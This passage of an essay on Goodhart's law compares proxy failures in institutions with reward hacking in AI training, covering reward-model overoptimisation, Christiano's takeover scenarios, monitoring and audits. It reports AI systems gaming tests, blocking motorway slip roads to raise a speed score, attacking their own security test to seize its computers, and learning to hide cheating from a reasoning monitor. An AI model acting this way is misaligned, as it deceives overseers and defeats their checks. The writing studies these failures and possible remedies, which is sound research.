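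Terence Tao has described the underlying mathematical problem, which is that the place where a function reaches its maximum can be very unstable. An approximation that is good in typical cases may have its maximum somewhere completely different because of a few unusual ones. The loss is small if the error is small everywhere. If a score is never wrong by more than one point, the top-scoring option is at most two points worse than the best one, because its own score can be at most one point too high and the best option's score at most one point too low. There is no such limit on the loss if the approximation is good only in typical cases.

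Researchers have to check case by case whether real errors have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models on 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one set was ambiguous. This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' earlier finding that a model's answers got worse, because light-tailed, independent errors should never have that effect.

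Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors were not independent. The answers that a reward model overrates most may also tend to be bad, and overlong answers would be an example. They also accept that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

Errors that depend on the goal can do much more damage than independent ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the goal falls without limit as the proxy rises, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. The errors have the heaviest tails for the worst options. Investors who pick the fund with the highest reported profit could face a similar problem, because the funds whose reports are furthest from the truth may well be frauds.

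### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also measure one part of a goal perfectly and leave out the rest, as GDP did in the village with the tannery. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has several features that people want more of, but resources are limited, so nobody can keep increasing all of them indefinitely. A machine maximises a proxy that depends on only some of these features.

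They prove that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that one of the missing features is still above its minimum.
2. The machine can lower it a little without affecting the proxy, and this frees some resources.
3. It can spend those resources on a feature that the proxy does include.
4. The proxy rises, so the machine had not yet maximised it.

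The clerk's uncounted hours in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fell to zero for much the same reason. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a related proof by Wang and Huang that an agent judged on a limited set of measures must put too little into the kinds of quality those measures omit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a system that ranks posts for a website. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement into the proxy.

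Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can go below zero. The total is 16. As the system shifts resources towards its proxy, revenue and engagement, it can bring all four features to 5, for a total of 20, the highest possible. If it keeps going, revenue and engagement each end at about 7.1, the other two end at zero, and the total falls to about 14.1, below where it started. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own version, every possible pair of features used as the proxy eventually led to a loss.

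Driving a feature to its minimum is not always a mistake. Suppose that a unit of x and a unit of y require the same resources, but the unit of y is worth twice as much. Somebody who maximises y alone will give up all of x, which is the right choice. Similarly, a hospital is right to stop offering a useless treatment in order to shorten its queues.

The theorem also doesn't show whether an organisation has slack. Wentworth discusses the old story of Soviet nail factories that were judged on the number of nails they made, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. If such a factory starts with a mould that makes nails far too big, a smaller mould gives it more nails and better ones. Pushing the count does harm only once the factory has to trade size against number.

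Wentworth expects most real organisations to have reached that point already, because nobody objects to an improvement with no downside, so somebody has usually made it. Pushing one measure further must then worsen another. The overall result can still improve for a while, for instance if a perfectionist factory was making too few nails.

English hospitals may have had more slack than this argument assumes, partly because their budgets were rising, so they could shorten some waits without making care worse. The eye clinic either had no such slack or did not find it.

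### When neglect leaves people worse off

A philosopher, Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example to ask when maximising an incomplete proxy makes things worse. There are two features, x for happiness and y for beauty, and the true goal is x + y. Neither can be below zero, and resources limit them so that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each extra unit of a feature therefore takes twice as many resources as the one before. An even split is best. Then 2^x = 2^y = 10, so x and y are both about 3.32 and their total is about 6.64.

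Now suppose that beauty is hard to measure, so somebody maximises x alone. They end with y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25. The table shows one way to get there from (3, 3) if the optimiser lowers y only when it has to.

| x | y | True total | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | The start, with resources to spare |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 | The spare resources run out |
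| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | The total is back where it began |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 | Small gains in x now cost a lot of y |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 | x is as high as it can go |

Gaining the last quarter of a unit of x reduces y by two units. If the starting point is (2, 2) instead, the total rises from 4 to 6 and then falls to 4.25. Maximising x still loses most of the gain, but it leaves people slightly better off than doing nothing. Whether maximising the same proxy under the same resource limit improves on the status quo therefore depends on how good the status quo was.

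Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a general condition for harm, which they call compactness. It holds if, for any level of true value, going far enough in any direction either exhausts the available resources or takes true value below that level. They prove that when compactness holds and some neglected feature can fall far enough, maximising the proxy eventually pushes true value below any chosen level.

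Neth objects that this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it shows only that harm would follow if a neglected feature could fall far enough. The example meets the condition, but people who start at (2, 2) end up better off because beauty cannot fall below zero.

The compactness condition is too strong because it rules out any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. If value can never fall below zero, one can go on for ever in some directions without dropping below that level. Neth shows this by mapping the total, x + y, onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing how the arrangements rank. Compactness now fails, but maximising x does the same kind of harm as before.

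Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: every best possible arrangement keeps at least one neglected feature above its minimum.
- Actual Balance: some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and every possible arrangement that puts it at its minimum is worse than today's.

Combined with the theorem about neglected features, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy will not lead to the best outcome, and Actual Balance implies that maximising it will eventually leave people worse off than they are now. In the example, Minimal Balance always holds. Actual Balance holds when the start is (3, 3), which is worth 6, because no arrangement without beauty is worth more than 4.25. It fails when the start is (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

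Both conditions require less than compactness does. Actual Balance only requires that people can rank outcomes as better or worse, without saying by how much. It comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it more or less states that losing the neglected feature would be bad. But it turns a vague worry into a question people can answer about a particular target, namely whether any amount of what we count would make up for losing all of what we don't. For the eye clinic the answer is clearly no, because no number of prompt first appointments makes up for having no follow-up care.

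### Proxies that only correlate with the goal

Many proxies tend to rise and fall with the goal without being part of it. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a good proxy of this kind as one that is positively correlated with the true reward under some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the ordinary behaviour did.

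One example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal is to shorten everybody's journey, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, a higher average speed means shorter journeys. An AI trained to raise average speed learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway with its cars. Traffic already on the motorway then moved freely, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely.

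Laidlaw and colleagues found a similar pattern in all five of their tests. Higher numbers are better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Task | Proxy | True reward, ordinary behaviour | True reward after training on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost | −12.26 | −29.57 |
| Insulin doses | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 |
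| Chatbot answers | Score from a smaller reward model | 16.37 | 9.16 |
| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards making them look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 |

Most of these tasks were already known examples of reward hacking, so the five-out-of-five result doesn't show how often it happens. It does show that a correlation in ordinary data is weak evidence about what maximising the proxy will do. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a slip road, so records of their driving contain almost no information about what happens when someone does.

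Laidlaw and colleagues also worked out how much improvement a correlation can guarantee:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D)) ÷ r

Here r is the correlation under ordinary behaviour, and both gains are in standard deviations. D, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far the new behaviour departs from the ordinary one, both in what the system does and in the situations it gets into. With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a D of 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or 0.5. If D is 4, the lower bound falls to −0.25, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

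The formula gives only a lower limit, so the true gain may still be positive in that case. But the formula explains why a modest change based on a decent proxy is usually safe and a radical one may not be. Blocking a slip road makes D very large, because the system then spends much of its time in situations that ordinary drivers almost never create.

### Where the turning point lies

These results are much better at explaining why a proxy can fail than at predicting when it will. The theorem about neglected features describes the end state of maximisation, which an organisation may never get near. Neth accepts that the argument is about the long run, but adds that it seems "foolish to hope that we're all dead before we see proxy failure". The model also leaves out luck, rivals and outside events, so every change in it comes from the optimiser.

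El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction of the options than about √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. That limit is roughly the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14 per cent for 0.99. Safely picking the top 1 per cent would require a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule does not apply everywhere. If it did, almost no employer could justify using a test to choose one person from a hundred. It fails even in one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own examples, where both the goal and the error had heavy tails. Under the rule, harm should have begun at about the top one in 256, but it appeared only at around the top one in four million. Someone who sees the scores but not the true goal cannot easily tell which case they are in.

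In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI, for example by stopping training early or restricting the size of the model. They argue that no formal objective fully captures what developers want, and that training never achieves even the formal objective exactly. Because nobody can write down the true goal, nobody can measure how far the objective departs from it under extreme optimisation. Developers therefore cannot know in advance when the objective will stop being a useful guide, and a capable enough system might resist correction once they had passed that point.

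In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a related conclusion about agents with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent tends to cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. For example, a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world to suit it. An untrained robot is safer because it just falls over and lies there. They also prove that limiting an agent's capability by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable, much as stopping at the right moment did in Neth's example.

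The case for caution is reasonable, particularly where a mistake would be irreversible. Maier and colleagues are less convincing when they call severe failure a plausible default. The theorems they rely on cover particular kinds of error, and the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested mostly seemed to have the milder kind. Their argument also makes the limit hard to set, because developers who cannot locate the breaking point cannot tell whether a given limit is safely below it, past it, or so low that most of the benefit is lost.

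People usually find the turning point by checking the proxy against a better measure. Gao and colleagues used their "gold" model, and the economists who studied the four-hour limit used death records. Such measures are often too slow or expensive to use for every decision, but an organisation can still check them occasionally.

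## What differs between institutions and AI, and which remedies work

Economists used death records to judge hospitals' four-hour target, but their study came out about 15 years after the target began. An AI company can test a model against a better measure overnight, but its models can also find the flaws in a score far faster than a hospital manager could.

### How a bank differs from a model in training

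Suppose one in every 10,000 attempts turns up a trick for raising a score. A bank clerk who tries something new each week would need about 190 years to find it. A model that makes a million attempts in training would find it about 100 times, and each success would make it more likely to use the trick again. At the bank, a trick also had to spread from one person to another, and some people refused to copy it, whereas every copy of a trained model tends to use the same tricks.

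Conscience and the law restrain people, and most employees under Wells Fargo's quotas probably never forged a signature. But a model cannot go to prison or lose a pension. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies the economics and law of hiring someone to act on your behalf to AI. He argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work badly on agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Some models behave as if they had scruples. For example, GPT-6 Astra never lied in the vending simulation. But this behavior comes from training, and training on a flawed score can weaken it.

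People working to a target usually know its purpose. A hospital manager who called a trolley in a hallway a bed understood that patients needed beds, while the AI that blocked slip roads had no information that people wanted shorter journeys. This once clear difference between people and machines is disappearing. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 gamed tests even when its instructions made the intent clear, though strict wording reduced this.

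Researchers can rerun an AI's failure with one thing changed, which nobody can do with Stafford Hospital. However, a model that detects it is being tested may behave differently. It is less clear whether an institution or a model is easier to inspect. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) argues that people who tamper with an institution's figures tend to get caught because others can understand how the institution works, and that this may not be true of machine learning. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a model is easier to inspect than a person, though probably not easier than a whole institution.

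Developers can also change a target quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within four days, while Wells Fargo kept its sales goals for 12 years after Carrie Tolstedt warned about relying on one metric.

Staff can game a quota and an AI model can game a reward for the same reason. An imitation scores as well as the real thing, and whoever is trying to raise the score has more chances to find the imitation than the designer had to rule it out. The difference is in what happens when the incentive changes. Wells Fargo's staff had purposes of their own before the quota, and the quality of new accounts recovered after the bank eased its goals and policed sales more closely. A reward changes the model itself. If a company stops rewarding a model for passing tests, the model keeps whatever habits it has learned, and the company has to train them out using a score that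 detects them. However, the company can also go back to an earlier copy of the model, which a bank can't do with its staff.

### Christiano's argument that society will get what it measures

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, applied this worry to a whole society in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought that AI would probably not fail through one malicious system seizing power by surprise. The first half of the essay describes a slower failure:

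1. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure over short periods. If I want Bob to vote for Alice, I can try many messages and keep the ones that work. If I want to help Bob decide whether Alice would make a good leader, no quick result tells me whether I have succeeded.
2. Machine learning can try vastly more strategies, so it widens the gap between the two kinds of goal.
3. People will want to use this power, so they will give AI systems proxies. Companies will pursue profit, and police forces will pursue fewer complaints and a stronger reported sense of security. Eventually the systems will do this by manipulating customers or hiding the police's failures.
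4. For a while people will notice and repair the proxies. As the world gets more complicated, that job will become too hard for them, and they will hand it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable.
5. In the end, the combined effort of millions of such systems will resist any large reform. Countries that hold back will fall behind, and because most people really will be getting richer, there may be no moment at which everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

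The second half concerns AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because scoring well is a good way to gain influence. It might behave helpfully only until it no longer had to, and in that case tests for good behaviour would mostly reward it for seeming good.

Clarke gives several reasons why people would not simply reverse the slow failure. Anyone who gives up AI alone loses to competitors, and the people who profit from it will lobby against limits. Once AI does the work of doctors and lawyers, the medical and law schools may close, so nobody will have the skills to take over again. Clarke compares this to the Māori in the early nineteenth century. Each chief had good reason to trade land for guns, because tribes without guns lost wars to tribes that had them, but together they lost control of New Zealand. Clarke picked this example because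 it fits, so it is weak evidence of how often societies fail to turn back.

People have usually noticed when a new tool solved the wrong problem, and stopped using it for that. George Dantzig, who invented a standard method for solving optimisation problems, recalled in *The Diet Problem* (1990) that he once had a computer plan his meals. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar, and after he ruled that out, the next had 200 bouillon cubes a day. He gave up on the plans and ate sensibly. But Dantzig's computer only gave advice. An AI system that runs a supply chain acts on its answer before anybody has read it, and its mistakes are unlikely to be as obvious as 500 gallons of vinegar.

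The economist Robin Hanson made a more theoretical objection in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias. Economists have studied for decades how employers lose out when they cannot see everything their agents know and do, and they have not found that cleverer agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents and still predict modest losses. Hanson's example is a twelve-year-old king choosing ministers, where it is far from obvious that the king would do worse with more capable ones.

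Carlier and Davidson, in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, accept that the two problems are similar but argue that economists have mostly studied different situations. For example, the employer in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows what the employee could do and can rely on the contract. *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, another reply to Hanson, argues that we can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI. Hanson's own list of what makes agents troublesome includes hidden actions and the ability to coordinate, and capable AI systems could well hide more of their actions and coordinate better. His objection is still useful because it shows that the argument for disaster depends on people losing the ability to check what they are getting, as well as on the AI's intelligence.

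Debate should therefore focus on the fourth step. At Wells Fargo and the English hospitals, people could check the proxy against something the measured party did not control, such as a customer's complaint, a court or a register of deaths. Christiano's scenario requires AI systems to take over those checks too, and to do them badly in ways people cannot see. In a comment on the essay, Carl Shulman doubted that a world where AI systems had only partly failed would last. He argued that if the systems were fairly well behaved, people would use them to fix the remaining problems, and if they were not, people would lose control altogether.

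### Christiano's position in November 2026

In 2019 Christiano told Shulman that the most likely outcome was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He is now much more worried. In three lectures in Toronto, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". If companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about even. He hopes they will be more careful, and stresses that any such number is a subjective opinion.

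His estimates have also changed quickly. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. By mid-November, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

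Christiano's emphasis has moved from society's proxies to the training score. He argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In his main example, AI agents taking a security test for OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ended up in control of the computers running the test. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he said that this and similar events had done "very small-scale harms", but that far more capable systems might do irreversible harm.

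The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks many people will not believe such an incident could escalate. Mowshowitz takes the danger seriously but lists ways it could end better. An AI that had secured its reward might not seek control of anything else, or people might notice in time. The incident is good evidence that a model will attack its own test to score well, but much weaker evidence about what such a model would do next.

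According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks better graders will help with the next few generations of models, but that no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligent system under control. He wants companies to slow down now. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself.

### Using several measures at once

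Wells Fargo's staff gamed the bank's extra quality measures one after another. AI developers have tried a stricter approach, training several reward models and trusting an answer only if all of them score it highly.

Suppose three reward models score one answer 7, 7 and 6 and another 12, 5 and 4. The second answer has the higher average, but one model seems to have overrated it. If the developers compare the answers by their lowest scores, the first wins by 6 to 4.

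Thomas Coste, Usman Anwar, Robert Kirk and David Krueger tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with groups of reward models, and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to make it more realistic. When they picked the best of many answers, judging each answer by the lowest score from any model in the group almost eliminated the decline in true quality and improved performance by up to 70 per cent. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it.

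The reward models in a group can correct each other's errors only if they make different mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, mostly at Google, found that groups did better than single reward models, particularly when the members had been trained separately from the beginning. But some gaming survived because every member made the same mistake, such as overrating answers set out as lists. Neth makes the same point about proxies in general, that a set of measures can still miss whatever nobody can measure.

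### Measures that carry no reward

A measure is more trustworthy if nobody gains from raising it. In 1996 Chicago began to hold pupils back and put schools on probation for low test scores. Brian Jacob found in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005) that scores on the test that counted rose sharply, but younger pupils did no better than before on a separate state test that carried no penalties. Teachers had also put more children into special education and spent less time on science and social studies. Without the state test, the city would have had good reason to think that all its pupils were learning much more.

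Developers can do the same by keeping some tests out of training. OpenAI instead used thumbs-up clicks in training the flattering version of GPT-4o.

A measure that developers use to monitor a model can stop working once they also train the model on it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to read another's written reasoning and catch it planning to cheat on coding tasks. When they also penalised the second model for such plans during training, it learned to cheat without writing them down, so its reasoning was no longer a useful measure of whether it was cheating.

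This remedy finds problems but doesn't fix them, and it can become less reliable with repeated use. If a company discards every model that fails a private test and releases the first one that passes, it is selecting for whatever passes, even though it never trained on the test.

### Random audits

Audits can deter cheating even when they are too expensive to do every time. If a fake account earns a clerk $10 and auditors examine one account in 50, a penalty above $500 makes faking accounts unprofitable on average. If the auditors recognise only half of the fakes they examine, the penalty has to exceed $1,000.

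Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested audits on road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Projects normally had about a 4 per cent chance of being audited, but Olken had some villages told in advance that an audit was certain. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to work out what they should have cost. Missing spending was about 8 percentage points lower in the villages that knew they would be audited. However, officials there gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which auditors were less likely to object to.

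Brazil has chosen towns for audit by public lottery. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan estimated in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018) that a past audit reduced later corruption by about 8 per cent. The effect is modest, but the estimate is credible because the towns chosen by lottery did not differ systematically from the others.

Developers could audit AI in the same way, by having experts examine a small random share of a model's work during training and penalizing cheating heavily. The arithmetic is the same, but a model has many more chances to learn which kinds of cheating the auditors miss. Auditors who missed as much cheating as the AI monitors in ImpossibleBench did would leave a lot of it unpunished.

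### Stopping early

If optimizing a proxy helps at first and harms later, one can stop before the harm begins. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Jacek Karwowski and colleagues give a rule for when to stop. They treat the proxy and the true goal as directions, and assume that the designers know the largest possible angle between them. Training at first moves roughly straight towards the proxy. When it reaches a limit, it has to turn and move along that limit. The true goal still rises as long as the angle of that turn plus the angle between the proxy and the true goal is below 90 degrees. Beyond that it may fall, so the rule is to stop.

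In Neth's example, the proxy is happiness and the true goal is the sum of happiness and beauty, so the angle between the proxy and the goal is 45 degrees. The optimiser starts with 3 units of each and raises happiness until resources run out. To raise it further, the optimiser would have to turn by about 56 degrees and sacrifice beauty. Because that turn is larger than 45 degrees, it stops there, at the highest total on its path.

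Karwowski and colleagues proved that their stopping rule prevents a decline in the true reward. In their simulations, pushing the proxy eventually reduced the true reward in about a fifth of cases. The rule often stopped too soon there and gave up some of the possible benefit. The harder problem is that the rule depends on the angle between the proxy and the true goal, which is difficult to estimate without knowing the true goal.

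Neth considers a looser version in which people watch whether things are getting better or worse, and stop if they get worse. This seems plausible for public policy, but Neth objects that the damage may take years to appear, and that things may get worse for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster, while the policy is doing good. The proxy may also do harm from the first day, in which case stopping only limits the loss. With an AI system, stopping also requires that the system let people switch it off.

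### Replacing the proxy as it wears out

People could also move to a new proxy each time the old one stops working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this can reach the best outcome if the proxy always includes the features that currently matter most and least, and everything else stays fixed. The system then only gives up something unimportant for something important.

Neth objects that this assumes away the original problem. To know which features matter most at each moment, people would have to measure every feature and its effect on the true goal, and if they could do that, they would not need a proxy. They would also have to hold constant things they can't measure. And the theorem relies on the compactness condition, which Neth rejects.

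Modest, regular updates to a measure do help. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (2022), Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic improved their assistant by collecting new human comparisons of the latest model's answers and retraining the reward model about once a week. The new comparisons covered the unusual answers the model had begun to give, but could not correct for mistakes that the human raters kept making. In institutions, frequent changes to a measure also prevent people from comparing this year's figure with last year's.

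### Weakening the incentive

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests that a smaller reward will cause less neglect of unmeasured work. Two experiments with teachers show that the size of the reward is not the only thing that matters. *Teacher Performance Pay* (2011), by Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman, reports one in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, where teachers were offered bonuses for their pupils' test results. The bonuses averaged about 3 per cent of annual pay. After two years, these teachers' pupils scored higher than other pupils by 0.27 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.17 in language. They also did better in science and social studies, which earned no bonus.

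Paul Glewwe, Nauman Ilias and Michael Kremer had tried something similar in Kenya, with prizes worth up to 43 per cent of a month's salary, or just under 4 per cent of a year's. According to their *Teacher Incentives* (2010), scores rose on some exams, but the gains did not last. Teachers ran more exam-preparation sessions and were absent as often as before. Similar rewards led to better teaching in one place and mostly to coaching in the other, though the tests and schools also differed. Keeping an incentive weak limits how much people will sacrifice for a measure but does not correct the measure's flaws.

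### Dropping the measure

An organisation can also give up the measure and rely on judgement. The University of California did this with the SAT and ACT, the standard American admissions tests. Its governing board voted in 2020 to phase them out, largely because it thought they were unfair to poorer applicants. From 2021 its admissions staff could not consider the scores, but they still had grades, essays and information about each applicant's school. The university's faculty task force had advised keeping the tests for the time being, after finding that they predicted first-year results better than school grades did.

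In November 2025 a working group of staff and administrators at the San Diego campus reported that the number of new students with mathematics skills below high-school level had risen from about 30 in 2020 to more than 900 in 2025, about one in eight of the entering class. Most of these students, about one in 12 of the class, were below middle-school level. In an earlier remedial class, more than 60 per cent of students could not divide a fraction by two. School grades were a poor guide to these gaps, since over a quarter of the students in the 2024 remedial class had a perfect average in school mathematics.

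The report attributes this to the pandemic, grade inflation and the campus's decision to admit more students from schools with many disadvantaged pupils, as well as to the missing tests. The pandemic is a strong candidate because most students who started in 2025 were about 13 when schools closed, the age at which they would normally have been consolidating fractions and starting algebra. The other University of California campuses dropped the tests too, and Rose Horowitch reported in *The Atlantic* that their numbers of unprepared students had doubled or tripled, far less than the thirtyfold rise at San Diego. Something particular to San Diego must explain much of the difference, probably its choice of schools. Several things changed at once, so the effect of any one policy can't be determined from the result, which is the difficulty Neth describes.

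The pandemic may explain why so many applicants were weak at mathematics, but it does not explain why the university could not tell which ones they were. Admissions staff who saw a perfect grade and no test score had little way of knowing whether a student could do fractions, and a test would have identified many who could not. Some of these students would still have deserved a place, and the university could have planned their teaching before they arrived. The working group warned that admitting badly unprepared students risks harming the people the policy is meant to help.

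Dropping the tests made the university rely more on school grades, which are also a proxy and which teachers can inflate. The working group recommended that the university re-examine standardised tests, and that San Diego build a "Math Index" that uses applicants' school records to predict how well prepared they are.
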